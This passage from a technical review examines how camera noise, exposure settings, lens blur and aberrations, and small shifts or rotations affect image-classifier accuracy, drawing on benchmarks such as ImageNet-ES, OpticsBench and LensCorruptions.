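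The noise strength is often arbitrary too. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) uses standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, chosen to make the images look about as degraded as those with other corruptions. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, 0.08, is eight times the noise at white in the example above and about 70 times the noise at the dark pixel. This comparison is rough because the example describes raw data.

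Simple Gaussian noise leaves out the dependence on brightness. It also leaves out the effects of the image signal processor, which *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) follows step by step:

- In raw data, the noise in one pixel is unrelated to the noise in the next.
- Most sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel. Demosaicing fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels, so neighbours come to share errors.
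- White balance multiplies the colour values and raises the noise.
- Gamma correction, which brightens dark tones, changes the relation between noise and brightness, so that noise no longer rises steadily with brightness.
- JPEG compression removes some of the noise.

Other measurements support this account. *NM-FlowGAN* (2023) finds that noise in finished phone photographs depends on brightness and is highly correlated between neighbouring pixels. *A Generative Model for Digital Camera Noise Synthesis* (2023) attributes the correlation to demosaicing and concludes that independent noise is an adequate model for raw data but not for finished images. According to *How to Best Combine Demosaicing and Denoising?* (2024), the correlation is stronger in the colour channels, where the remaining noise forms broad patches, than in brightness.

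When software shrinks an image for a classifier, the amount of noise that remains depends on how correlated the noise is between pixels. Averaging a block of 16 pixels reduces independent noise to a quarter but does not reduce an error that all 16 share. A test with independent noise can therefore be too harsh at full size and too mild after shrinking.

Some camera images contain little noise. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) estimated the noise in its real images, after processing and downsizing, at less than half the gap between two neighbouring brightness values. For a well-lit camera like that one, a heavy noise test is a poor measure of how a classifier performs in ordinary operation.

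### Does realistic noise change the result?

A good experiment would test a classifier on the same images with noise calibrated to a camera and with simple Gaussian noise of equal strength, then compare both results with those on real noisy photographs. Such a comparison is hard to find. In *HOLE*, ResNet-50 scored 63.0% under Gaussian noise and 10.0% under Poisson noise, while the vision transformer stayed above 89% under both. But the Poisson noise was not calibrated to a camera, and there is no evidence that the two types of noise were comparable in strength.

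Most of the direct evidence concerns denoisers, programs that remove noise from photographs. *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (2019) found that denoisers worked better on real JPEG photographs when their training images had realistic noise instead of simple Gaussian noise. Bhatt and Kaiser compared a denoiser's results on real and simulated noise. The difference was 54–64% smaller with their calibrated noise than with noise based on the manufacturers' values. But a classifier may be able to ignore much of the noise that a denoiser has to model closely.

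Object detection is closer to classification. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) lists detection and recognition in the dark among the uses of its calibrated noise model. In *Rawgment* (2022), Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues trained a person detector on 18,880 images, mostly in normal light, and tested it on 2,800 images with extreme darkness or contrast. About half of the test images also had strong camera shake.

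Simulations of darkness commonly make the mistake of scaling down the noise along with the signal. Yoshimura and colleagues correct this by darkening the raw image and then adding the missing noise. For example, if a program darkens a pixel with 100 electrons to a quarter of its brightness, the noise falls from 11.2 electrons to 2.8, and the SNR stays at 8.9. A real exposure with 25 electrons has a noise of √(25 + 25), or 7.1 electrons, and an SNR of only 3.5. Their method therefore adds 6.5 electrons of noise to the darkened pixel.

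The method reportedly doubled accuracy in difficult conditions, but it also changes brightness, contrast and blur more realistically, so the gain cannot all be credited to the noise. The case for calibrated noise in classifier tests therefore rests mostly on physics and on results from other tasks.

### ISO, shutter speed and aperture

Photographers and automatic cameras control exposure with three settings, and each has a cost.

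**Shutter speed** is how long the sensor collects light. Halving it halves the number of photons, which lowers the SNR in the 10,000-photon example from 100 to 71. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves.

**Aperture** is the size of the opening in the lens, written as an f-number. A smaller f-number means a larger opening, which lets in more light but keeps a narrower range of distances in focus.

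**ISO** sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Amplification multiplies signal and noise alike, so in EMVA's model it cancels out of the SNR, apart from a small rounding effect. High-ISO pictures look noisy mainly because the sensor collected less light. A high ISO also makes bright areas clip sooner, because fewer electrons are enough to reach white.

For example, if a pixel needs 10,000 electrons to register as white at ISO 250, it needs only about 156 at ISO 16,000. With read noise of 5 electrons at both settings, the signal-to-noise ratio at white falls from 100 to about 12.

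Auto exposure sets the camera's exposure based on the measured brightness of the scene. Camera makers design it to produce pictures that look right to people, but a classifier may do better with different settings.

### ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES-Diverse

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES in 2024 to test classifiers under real changes in light and camera settings. It contains 202,000 photographs of 2,000 originals from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They displayed the originals on a 55-inch screen and photographed them with a Canon camera, with two lamps on or off. The test half has 1,000 originals, each photographed in both lighting conditions with five auto-exposure shots and 27 manual settings. The manual settings combine three values each of ISO (250, 2,000 and 16,000), shutter speed (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1,000 second) and aperture (f/5, f/9 and f/16).

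A screen gives off its own light, so the lamps affect it less than an ordinary object. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore printed the same 1,000 test originals on A4 plastic banners and photographed them under six lighting conditions. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, has 192,000 photographs, 30,000 taken with auto exposure and 162,000 with the same 27 manual settings.

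The recorded signal changes by a factor of about 160,000 from the darkest combination of these manual settings to the brightest, so many of the photographs are nearly black or white. An average over all 27 settings mostly measures how well a classifier handles badly exposed pictures, which a working camera would seldom take.

The table gives the average accuracy of 12 classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and foundation models.

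| Choice of camera settings | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Original digital images, no recapture | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Random manual setting | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Best single manual setting for all images | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Ideal setting for each image and classifier | 95.4% | 77.3% |

The drop varied greatly between classifiers. Under auto exposure on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a ResNet-50 with standard training scored 17.6%, and the largest DINOv2 model scored 62.8%.

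A random setting beat auto exposure on ImageNet-ES, even though the random settings include very poor ones. The camera's light meter may have handled a bright screen in a dark room badly. If so, part of the accuracy drop comes from the test room and would not appear in ordinary use.

The 2024 study also tested whether digital corruptions prepare a classifier for real camera changes. Adding two strong augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, to a ResNet-50's training raised its accuracy on an ImageNet-C subset from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. In a separate comparison, replacing half of the training images with recaptured photographs raised ImageNet-ES accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8%. Those photographs came from the same room and camera as the test images, so the gain might be smaller with another camera.

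Neither collection tests every drawback of a camera setting. Because the photographed pictures are flat and still, a slow shutter never blurs a moving object and a wide aperture never leaves the background out of focus. A method that does well here by choosing long exposures could do worse on a road, where objects move.

### Lens: choosing settings by confidence

Lens, the method in the 2025 paper, tries to find a better photograph without changing the classifier. The camera photographs the scene with several settings, and the classifier labels each photograph. Lens keeps the photograph with the highest confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives its top label.

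Suppose a classifier's highest class probabilities for three photographs are 0.40, 0.85 and 0.60. Lens keeps the second photograph and its predicted label. The method needs no correct labels or extra training, but it fails if the classifier is confidently wrong, a limitation that Baek and colleagues acknowledge.

Capturing all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, but using only the 18 fastest settings cuts this to 0.16 seconds. On ImageNet-ES, the small network EfficientNet-B0 reached 78.6% accuracy with the fastest settings, compared with 77.8% with all settings. On the darker printed images, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 31.4% with the fastest settings because short exposures collect too little light.

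Im, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Plasticity*, also found large gains from Lens. A CLIP model scored 37.7% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse with auto exposure and 61.1% with Lens. Their own method reached 67.3%. It selects several photographs whose internal features resemble those of ordinary ImageNet images, then takes a vote among the confident predictions. But this paper and the Lens paper share an author and use the same photographs, so the newer results cannot reveal a problem with how those photographs were made.

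### The 2026 replication

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested Lens on new photographs. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 originals, chosen at random, and photographed them with a Sony camera at five light levels. At each level, they used three auto-exposure shots and the same 27 manual settings as before.

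Yuan and colleagues photographed small and large prints, each with a wide view and again zoomed in. In the small prints, each image pixel was one dot at 600 dots per inch, so a typical picture 500 pixels wide was about 2 cm across. The large prints were 13 cm wide. The team also photographed four real objects, described below.

| Photographs | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Ideal setting for each image |
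|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ImageNet-ES-Diverse, same 20 originals | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |
| Real objects | 62.5% | 51.4% | 54.9% | 97.9% |

Lens led auto exposure by 20.6 points on the released photographs, but auto exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points in the four new print set-ups. With only 20 prints, such small leads do not show that auto exposure is better. The loss of Lens's 20.6-point lead is much stronger evidence, because the originals and the classifiers were the same.

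Averages also hide some differences between classifiers. With small prints and a wide view, Lens raised the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 20% to 33% but lowered that of the smaller DINOv2 model from 83% to 76%.

Most of the change came from auto exposure. Accuracy with auto exposure was 25.5 points higher on the new small prints with a wide view than on the released photographs, while accuracy with Lens was 3.3 points higher. The released auto-exposure pictures look darker and blurrier than the new ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Canon camera may have set its exposure for the large white page around the picture, leaving the picture too dark. The new small prints also sat on a white page, so this explanation would require the two cameras to measure light differently. Print quality, focus and lighting could also have contributed, and the uncropped originals needed to check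 are not public.

With a wide view, enlarging the print raised accuracy under auto exposure from 53.9% to 86.3% with the same subjects, lights and camera. A low score on recaptured photographs can therefore come from a small or poor print as well as from the light and camera settings that the test is meant to study.

The real objects were scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, each shown in dim reflected light, light from the front and light from behind. Scores averaged 11 points higher with auto exposure than with Lens. But each classifier was tested on only 12 combinations of object and light, so one changed answer moves its score by 8.3 points. The test therefore supports the results from the prints only weakly.

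Choosing the ideal exposure for each image still gained 8 to 25 points over auto exposure in the print set-ups, and 35 points with the real objects. The best single setting gained almost nothing, so a camera would have to adapt its exposure to each image to get the benefit.

The ideal figures are too optimistic as a target, however, because they count an image as correct if the classifier gets it right in any one of the 27 manual photographs. Random guessing among 200 classes would succeed at least once in 27 independent tries about 13% of the time. The test on real objects left more room for chance successes, because it used 288 settings and counted any of 118 ImageNet dog classes as correct for the dog. A usable method has to recognise the good photograph without knowing the label, and the classifier's confidence was not a reliable enough guide in these new tests.

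## Blur, lens faults and a change of lens

A real lens spreads the light from one point in the scene over a small patch of the sensor, whereas a perfect lens would focus it onto one point. The pattern of light in that patch is the point spread function (PSF). The patches from neighbouring points overlap, which blurs the picture.

### Blur as convolution

Convolution is the operation that adds up the overlapping patches. For one colour channel:

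blurred(x, y) = sum over u and v of h(u, v) × sharp(x − u, y − v)

Here h is the PSF, stored as a small grid of weights called a kernel. The weights add up to 1, so the picture keeps its overall brightness. For example, a kernel with the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 turns a single bright pixel of value 100 into three pixels of 25, 50 and 25.

Using one kernel for a whole photograph is a simplification, because the real PSF varies with position, colour and distance. Most lenses perform worse for light that passes through at an angle and lands near the edge of the sensor. Glass bends blue light more than red, and a lens can focus on only one distance at a time. To account for position, simulators divide the picture into patches and blur each with its own kernel, as in *Towards Blind Lens Aberration Correction via Large LensLib Pre-training* (2025).

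Blur mixes light, but the pixel values in a finished photograph are not proportional to light. An equal mix of white and black should have a pixel value of about 188 out of 255, but averaging the finished values gives only 128, which is too dark. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (Lee, Kim and Cho, 2026) therefore blurs images while the values are still proportional to light, and only then applies the rest of the camera's processing. Blur added to a finished photograph is also too faint around bright lamps, because a headlight may be far brighter than the sensor's limit but is recorded only as that limit.

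### Defocus, heat and ageing

A point that is out of focus spreads into a disc. For a simple lens, the diameter of the disc on the sensor is:

diameter = (f ÷ N) × (|d − s| ÷ d) × f ÷ (s − f)

Here f is the focal length, N the f-number, s the distance at which the lens is focused and d the distance to the object. The first term, f ÷ N, is the width of the lens opening.

An 8 mm lens at f/2 has an opening 4 mm wide. When it is focused at 10 m, it blurs a point 2 m away into a disc with a diameter of 4 × (8 ÷ 2) × 8 ÷ 9,992 = 0.0128 mm, or about 13 micrometres. That is about four pixels on a sensor with pixels 3 micrometres wide. For a point 5 m away, the disc is only 3.2 micrometres wide, and it is no larger for more distant points. This camera therefore blurs everything from 5 m outwards by about one pixel or less.

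The effect of a blur disc four pixels wide depends on how large the object is in the image and how much the image is later shrunk. The disc is about a seventh of the width of a traffic sign 30 pixels across. But if software shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels across to 224, the disc shrinks to a quarter of a pixel and practically disappears. The mildest defocus blur in ImageNet-C has a disc about 6 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is equivalent to more than 100 pixels in the 4,000-pixel photograph.

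To simulate defocus in a scene with depth, Lee and colleagues start from an estimated depth map, as 3D Common Corruptions does, and group pixels that need nearly the same blur into layers. They blur each layer separately and combine them so that near objects cover far ones. Without this layering, colour from a sharp object in front can leak into the blurred background.

Heat can put a fixed lens out of focus by expanding the plastic parts that hold it, as *Realistic Image Degradation with Measured PSF* (2018) explains for car cameras. If the gap between lens and sensor in the example grows by 20 micrometres, the camera focuses at about 2.4 m, and each point on a sign 10 m away blurs into a disc 10 micrometres across, or about three pixels. If the gap shrinks by the same amount, nothing is in focus, however near or far.

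A camera can lose focus even within its permitted temperature range. *Ambient temperature effects on camera images* (2020), a support page from the security camera maker i-PRO, warns that large temperature changes can reduce sharpness and advises running the autofocus again. Many car cameras have a fixed focus, so they cannot refocus. *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance* (2025) identifies ageing as another cause. A tester can simulate both effects by measuring the lens's point spread function (PSF) and changing the focus offset step by step.

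### Motion blur

When the camera or an object moves during the exposure, each point draws a line on the sensor. For sideways movement, the length of the line is:

length in pixels = distance moved × f ÷ (distance to the object × pixel width)

A cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second, 10 m in front of the same 8 mm lens, moves 5 cm during a 1/100 second exposure. This blurs each point on the cyclist into a line 40 micrometres long on the sensor, or 13 pixels. With a 1/1,000 second exposure, the line is 1.3 pixels long.

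The simplest simulation of motion blur averages copies of the picture shifted along a straight line. This is reasonable for a camera that pans steadily across a distant scene. It is wrong for a cyclist riding past a still camera, because only the cyclist should blur while the street behind stays sharp. Hand shake also tends to follow a curved path rather than a straight line.

### Aberrations and Zernike coefficients

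Even a well-focused lens has faults, called aberrations. Optical engineers describe them by treating light as a wave. A perfect lens would shape the wave into part of a sphere that converges on one point of the sensor. In a real lens, some parts of the wave run slightly ahead of this sphere and others behind it. The wavefront error W maps these differences across the lens opening.

Zernike polynomials are a standard set of shapes on a circle that add up to any such map:

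W = λ × (A₄Z₄ + A₅Z₅ + A₆Z₆ + …)

Each Z is one shape, λ is the wavelength of the light, and each coefficient A is the amount of that shape, in wavelengths. The first three terms only shift the wave or the image, so blur simulations usually leave them out. In the table, ρ is the distance from the centre of the opening (0 to 1) and φ is the angle around the centre. Astigmatism, coma and trefoil each have a second, rotated version.

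| Aberration | Zernike shape | What a point of light turns into |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 2ρ² − 1 | A disc |
| Astigmatism | ρ² cos 2φ | A cross, or a short line if combined with defocus |
| Coma | (3ρ³ − 2ρ) cos φ | A bright spot with a tail, like a comet |
| Spherical aberration | 6ρ⁴ − 6ρ² + 1 | A bright core with a halo |
| Trefoil | ρ³ cos 3φ | A three-pointed star |

A program obtains the PSF from W with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves:

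PSF = |Fourier transform of (opening × e^(−2πiW/λ))|²

The lens opening is represented as 1 where light can pass and 0 elsewhere. Because computing a PSF involves squaring, the PSFs of separate aberrations cannot simply be combined afterwards. Blurring a picture for astigmatism and then for coma gives a different result from a lens that has both.

A lens with chromatic aberration focuses each colour differently. To simulate this, the program uses different coefficients for red, green and blue and blurs each channel with its own kernel. White edges then get coloured fringes, which a plain disc blur does not produce.

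Testers can draw the coefficients at random or take them from real designs. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) draws random second-order coefficients, which cover defocus and astigmatism, to imitate windscreens. *Physics-consistent deep learning for blind aberration recovery in mobile optics* (2026) takes its coefficients from 109 smartphone lens designs and uses them to produce 110,090 blurred images.

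### What else changes with a new lens

Changing the lens most obviously changes the field of view, which is 2 × arctan(sensor width ÷ 2f), where f is the focal length. A sensor with 1,920 pixels of 3 micrometres is 5.76 mm wide, so an 8 mm lens covers 40 degrees and a 4 mm lens covers 72 degrees. The wider view makes every object smaller in the image. A sign 60 cm wide, seen from 30 m, covers 53 pixels with the 8 mm lens but only 27 with the 4 mm lens, which is in the range where Zhao and colleagues measured lower accuracy on traffic signs. Testers can simulate the loss of detail by shrinking the object in the image and enlarging it again, but they cannot add surroundings that the original lens did not capture.

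Distortion bends straight lines. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) treats it separately from sharpness, because a distorted picture can still be perfectly sharp. The simplest formula for radial distortion uses only the first coefficient, k₁:

distorted r = r × (1 + k₁r²)

Here r is the distance from the image centre divided by the focal length. A negative k₁ moves points inwards (barrel distortion) and a positive one moves them outwards (pincushion distortion). With the 8 mm lens and k₁ = −0.1, a point at the left or right edge moves inwards by about 12 pixels, and a point halfway to the edge moves by 1.6. The program moves each pixel to its new position and interpolates between pixels.

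Moderate distortion is mostly harmless to a classifier that receives a small cut-out. In this example, an object at the edge becomes about 4% narrower and 1% shorter. Fisheye lenses distort much more, and one coefficient is not enough to describe their distortion.

Vignetting darkens the picture towards the corners. In a simple lens, brightness falls with the fourth power of the cosine of the angle at which the light arrives. At the left and right edges, the 8 mm lens would keep 78% of the central brightness and the 4 mm lens 43%. Real lenses can darken the edges more or less than this. A simulation should darken the image before adding sensor noise, because the edges receive fewer photons. *The Differentiable Lens* (2022), a study of lens design for object detection, simulates blur first, then darkening and distortion.

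A new lens can also make windscreen faults more visible. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) explains that windscreens used to blur the picture by less than one pixel in ordinary car cameras. Telephoto lenses magnify this blur, and it varies from car to car, so a network trained on recordings from a few test cars may receive different images in production cars.

### OpticsBench

Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, tested whether blurs of the same strength but different shapes affect a classifier differently. Their benchmark, OpticsBench, has four corruptions, each at five severities: astigmatism, coma, trefoil, and a fourth that uses either defocus or spherical aberration. All four include some chromatic aberration.

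To make the comparison fair, Müller and colleagues matched each kernel to the disc used for defocus blur in ImageNet-C at the same severity. They varied the Zernike coefficients in steps of 0.1 wavelengths and kept the values that gave the best overall fit on several measures. One was MTF50, the fineness of detail at which a lens passes half the original contrast. They also compared the shapes of the kernels directly and checked how each kernel blurred standard test charts. The match is a compromise, since no single number captures the strength of a blur.

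They applied the kernels to the ImageNet validation images and tested about 70 networks. *Examining the Impact of Optical Aberrations to Image Classification* (Müller, Braun and Keuper, 2025), an extended version of the work, lists 13 typical networks, whose average accuracy fell from 76.6% to 42.7%. These blurs are severe, and both papers acknowledge that real lenses would usually blur a whole picture less.

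The damage also depends on how fine the differences between classes are. In the 2025 experiments, networks retrained to recognise 102 kinds of flower lost 34 points on average, while networks retrained to distinguish 196 car models lost 53. Differences in training explain part of this gap.

The ranking of networks changed with the shape of the blur. Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree, is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For the 50 networks that did best on disc blur at severity 4, the average τ between disc blur and the four OpticsBench corruptions was only 0.21. Several ResNet-50s trained with strong data augmentation ranked much higher on OpticsBench than on disc blur, especially one trained with DeepAugment. ConvNeXt, EfficientNet-B4 and Wide ResNet did comparatively badly on some or all of the aberrations. The large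 vision transformer was among the best on both disc blur and OpticsBench.

Without the specially trained ResNet-50s, τ rose to 0.34 for astigmatism, 0.29 for trefoil and 0.36 for the defocus and spherical corruption, but was only 0.06 for coma. These values are low partly because the networks were the top 50 on one test, and their scores are so similar that small differences can reorder them.

### Training with optical kernels

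OpticsAugment, from the same 2023 paper, blurs each training image with a randomly chosen kernel and blends the result with the original. The table shows accuracy at severity 3 for DenseNet-161, a convolutional network, on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The network's accuracy on clean images was 79.2% with standard training and 80.2% with OpticsAugment.

| Blur | Standard training | OpticsAugment | Gain |
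|---|---|---|---|
| Astigmatism | 26.8% | 57.0% | 30.2 points |
| Coma | 29.5% | 57.8% | 28.3 points |
| Defocus or spherical aberration | 27.0% | 56.7% | 29.7 points |
| Trefoil | 30.1% | 59.7% | 29.6 points |
| Plain disc | 32.0% | 50.4% | 18.5 points |

The first four gains overstate the method's benefit because the training and test kernels came from the same set. The plain disc was not used in training, so its gain of 18.5 points is a better guide to how the method handles an unfamiliar blur. On 19 ordinary corruptions, including noise and weather, OpticsAugment raised the accuracy of another convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, by 6.8 points on average.

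On the full ImageNet, the advantage was smaller. A ResNet-50 with OpticsAugment scored 41.7% on OpticsBench, compared with 33.2% for standard training and 40.8% for AugMix, which uses no optical kernels. Its clean accuracy was 74.2%, below the 76.1% for standard training and 77.5% for AugMix.

### LensCorruptions

Real lenses combine several aberrations, and most blur an image less than the kernels in OpticsBench do. For the 2025 paper, Müller and colleagues therefore built LensCorruptions from 718 published photographic lens designs. They sorted the designs by average MTF50 and picked 100 spread evenly from worst to best. A program traced light through each design and calculated the PSF for three colours at five distances from the centre of the image.

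Across 12 networks on ImageNet-100, average accuracy fell 13.2 points, from 81.0% to 67.8%. It fell 10.2 points at the centre of the image and about 17.6 near the edge. Not every lens fits this pattern, since a few in the collection were out of focus at the centre. Accuracy correlated closely with lens quality as measured by MTF50 (τ = 0.81), so MTF50 is a useful first guide when choosing a lens.

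| Network | Clean | LensCorruptions | OpticsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-large | 83.1% | 73.8% | 54.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 83.3% | 72.5% | 52.7% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 82.4% | 69.9% | 46.9% |
| ViT-large (vision transformer) | 81.9% | 69.4% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.4% | 68.7% | 46.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 79.3% | 62.2% | 41.7% |

ViT-large had the best OpticsBench score of all 12 networks but only the sixth-best score on the simulated lenses in LensCorruptions. The rank correlation τ, calculated from the published averages, is 0.61 between OpticsBench and LensCorruptions and 0.82 between clean accuracy and LensCorruptions. For these 12 networks, clean accuracy was therefore a better guide to performance with realistic lenses than the severe blur test in OpticsBench.

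LensCorruptions does not fully simulate replacing the lens on an existing camera. It leaves out distortion, lens flare, sensor noise and changes of blur with distance. Müller and colleagues also assigned each lens a pixel size, from 1 to 20 micrometres, to suit its sharpness. Poor lenses therefore got large pixels, which hide some of their blur. Changing the lens on a real camera leaves the pixel size the same, so a poor lens could reduce accuracy more than the test shows.

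The designs also leave out the small errors that factories make. When Müller and colleagues shifted one element of a simulated car lens sideways by 10 micrometres, astigmatism and coma increased towards the edge of the image. *Interpretable Adverse Lens Corruptions* describes a search for the most harmful blurs, in which a program adjusts the Zernike coefficients step by step to make a classifier fail. The result is a worst case, so it does not show how often such a lens would leave the factory.

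### Tests with physical lenses

There is little direct evidence on how different physical lenses affect classifiers. In the closest recent experiment, Yuan and colleagues took wide and zoomed-in views of the small prints with one zoom lens, at 28 mm and 70 mm. Zooming in made each print 2.5 times as large in the image, so the higher accuracy at 70 mm probably comes mostly from the extra detail and is weak evidence about the quality of the lens.

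Researchers have done more work on object detectors than on classifiers. *Analysis of the Impact of Lens Blur on Safety-Critical Automotive Object Detection* tests six detectors at several levels of lens defocus, using a new set of raw images. A similar design would work for classifiers. The tester would photograph the same objects with several lenses on one camera body, then repeat the test with several copies of each lens. The objects should appear the same size in every image, or the comparison will mix the effects of sharpness and magnification.

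### When a simple blur is enough

A disc is a good model for moderate defocus near the centre of the image, when the whole object is at about the same distance. A Gaussian kernel, which fades smoothly from the centre, can approximate several small blurs combined, such as those from a windscreen, a lens and the sensor's processing. If the blur covers less than a pixel after resizing, its exact shape hardly matters.

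A simple kernel can also roughly predict how much a blur will reduce accuracy. In the DenseNet-161 results with standard training, accuracy dropped by roughly 50 points, and the plain disc and the four matched aberrations differed by at most about 5 points. Some blur may have very little effect. In *SS-SFR* (2024), Gaussian blur halved the MTF50 of simulated driving scenes, but the performance of three object detectors changed by less than 2%.

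Disc and Gaussian kernels are poor at simulating blur that depends on direction or colour, such as blur from moving objects, coma near the edge of a wide-angle lens or coloured fringes around small symbols. They are also risky for choosing between networks with similar scores, because the ranking can change with the shape of the blur. In those cases, a team that knows its lens should use the lens's measured or calculated point spread function, with separate kernels for the centre and the edge of the image.

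## Shifts, rotations and changes of viewpoint

A camera mount can work loose, and a technician can refit a camera at a slightly different angle. The effect on the image depends on how the camera moves:

- Turning the camera left, right, up or down shifts the picture. With the 8 mm lens and 3-micrometre pixels used as an example above, a turn of 1 degree moves everything by about 47 pixels. If software shrinks the 1,920-pixel frame to 224 pixels across, the classifier receives a shift of about 5 pixels.
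- Rolling the camera around its line of sight rotates the picture.
- Moving the camera closer, or zooming in, makes objects larger.
- Moving the camera sideways changes the viewpoint. A 10 cm move shifts an object 2 m away by 133 pixels but an object 20 m away by only 13, and it can reveal surfaces that were hidden before.

### Simulating a moved camera

An affine transformation covers shifts, rotations, changes of scale and slanting (shear). It moves the point (x, y), measured from the image centre, to:

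x′ = ax + by + t
y′ = cx + dy + u

The numbers t and u are the shift. To rotate by an angle θ and enlarge by a factor s, the program sets a = d = s cos θ, b = −s sin θ and c = s sin θ. For example, rotating a 224-pixel image by 10 degrees moves the middle of the right edge from (112, 0) to about (110, 19).

Affine transformations keep parallel lines parallel, but the parallel edges of a sign seen at an angle appear to converge. A perspective transformation reproduces this effect by dividing both affine coordinates by gx + hy + 1, where g and h set its strength. It is exact for flat objects and for a camera that turns around the centre of its lens. It cannot reproduce a sideways camera movement through a scene with depth, because the photograph does not show what was behind the near objects.

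Simulating these movements has two side effects. The first is blur from interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, the program calculates where that point lay in the old one, which is usually between pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, which blurs fine detail. For instance, shifting stripes with pixel values 0, 1, 0, 1 by half a pixel gives a uniform 0.5. A rotation test therefore also tests robustness to mild blur, although shifts by whole pixels avoid the problem.

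The second side effect occurs at the border. Rotating a square image by 30 degrees leaves about 15% of the frame empty. Programs fill the gap with black, with a mirror image of the nearby content, or with pixels that left the frame on the opposite side (a cyclic shift). A real camera would capture new scenery there instead. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found that accuracy dropped significantly when they trained a network on one type of border, black or mirrored, and tested it on the other.

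A tester with larger originals can avoid filling by cropping after the transformation. A 224-pixel square rotated by 10 degrees fits inside a 260-pixel square.

### Why a one-pixel shift can change the label

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, explain that convolutional networks can be sensitive to small shifts because they repeatedly discard samples to save computation, typically by keeping every second value. Without this subsampling, a shifted image should produce shifted features, since the network applies the same filters at every position. Averaging the features over all positions, as many networks do, should then remove the effect of the shift.

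Take a row of features with fine stripes, and keep the first, third, fifth and seventh values:

| | Row of features | After keeping every second value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Shifted by one | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The stripes have vanished, and the average is either 0 or 1 depending on the shift. This is aliasing, in which a fine pattern sampled at too few points turns into a false coarse one. The sampling theorem requires at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern, and here only one is left.

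The effect builds up through the network. In the convolutional network InceptionResNetV2, the successive reductions multiply to a factor of about 60. The theory therefore guarantees an unchanged output only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel shift changes a classifier's top label, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they moved a randomly chosen crop diagonally by one pixel, the label changed in 5–14% of cases for VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. When they shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed in 11–29%. Two published versions of ResNet-50 gave 6% and 14% on the first test, so the details of training affect sensitivity to shifts, as does the network's design.

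Training on random crops seems to teach a network to ignore shifts mainly in images that resemble the training set, where photographers tend to centre their subjects and show them at a typical size. In the same experiments, labels almost never changed for crops that closely resembled training images, but they changed up to about 30% of the time for the most unusual crops. Labels may therefore also be less stable when a camera shows objects much smaller than they appeared in training.

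### Blurring before samples are dropped

The standard remedy in signal processing is anti-aliasing, which means blurring a signal before dropping samples. In the striped example, averaging neighbouring values gives 0.5 everywhere, whatever the shift.

*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) added this blurring step to existing networks. Max-pooling, a common way of shrinking features, takes the largest value in each small group. Zhang's version finds the largest value at every position, blurs the results, then keeps every second one. Ordinary max-pooling turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but gives 1, 1, 1, 1 if the row is shifted by one. With the blur, the results are 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer but not identical.

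Zhang measured how often ResNet-50 gave an image the same label after two different random shifts. The strongest filter tried on ImageNet raised this share from 89.2% to 91.3%, a modest gain that still left almost 9% of the pairs with different labels. Accuracy also rose, from 76.2% to 77.0%, although blurring removes information. The average error on ImageNet-C fell from 60.6% to 58.1%, and labels flipped less often on ImageNet-P.

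Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks on the small photographs with black borders, and a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the non-linear steps that follow the blur. Suppose blurring and dropping samples turns two shifted copies of a feature into 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, so their average over positions is the same. But if the next step sets every value of 5 or less to zero, the sums become 0 and 6.

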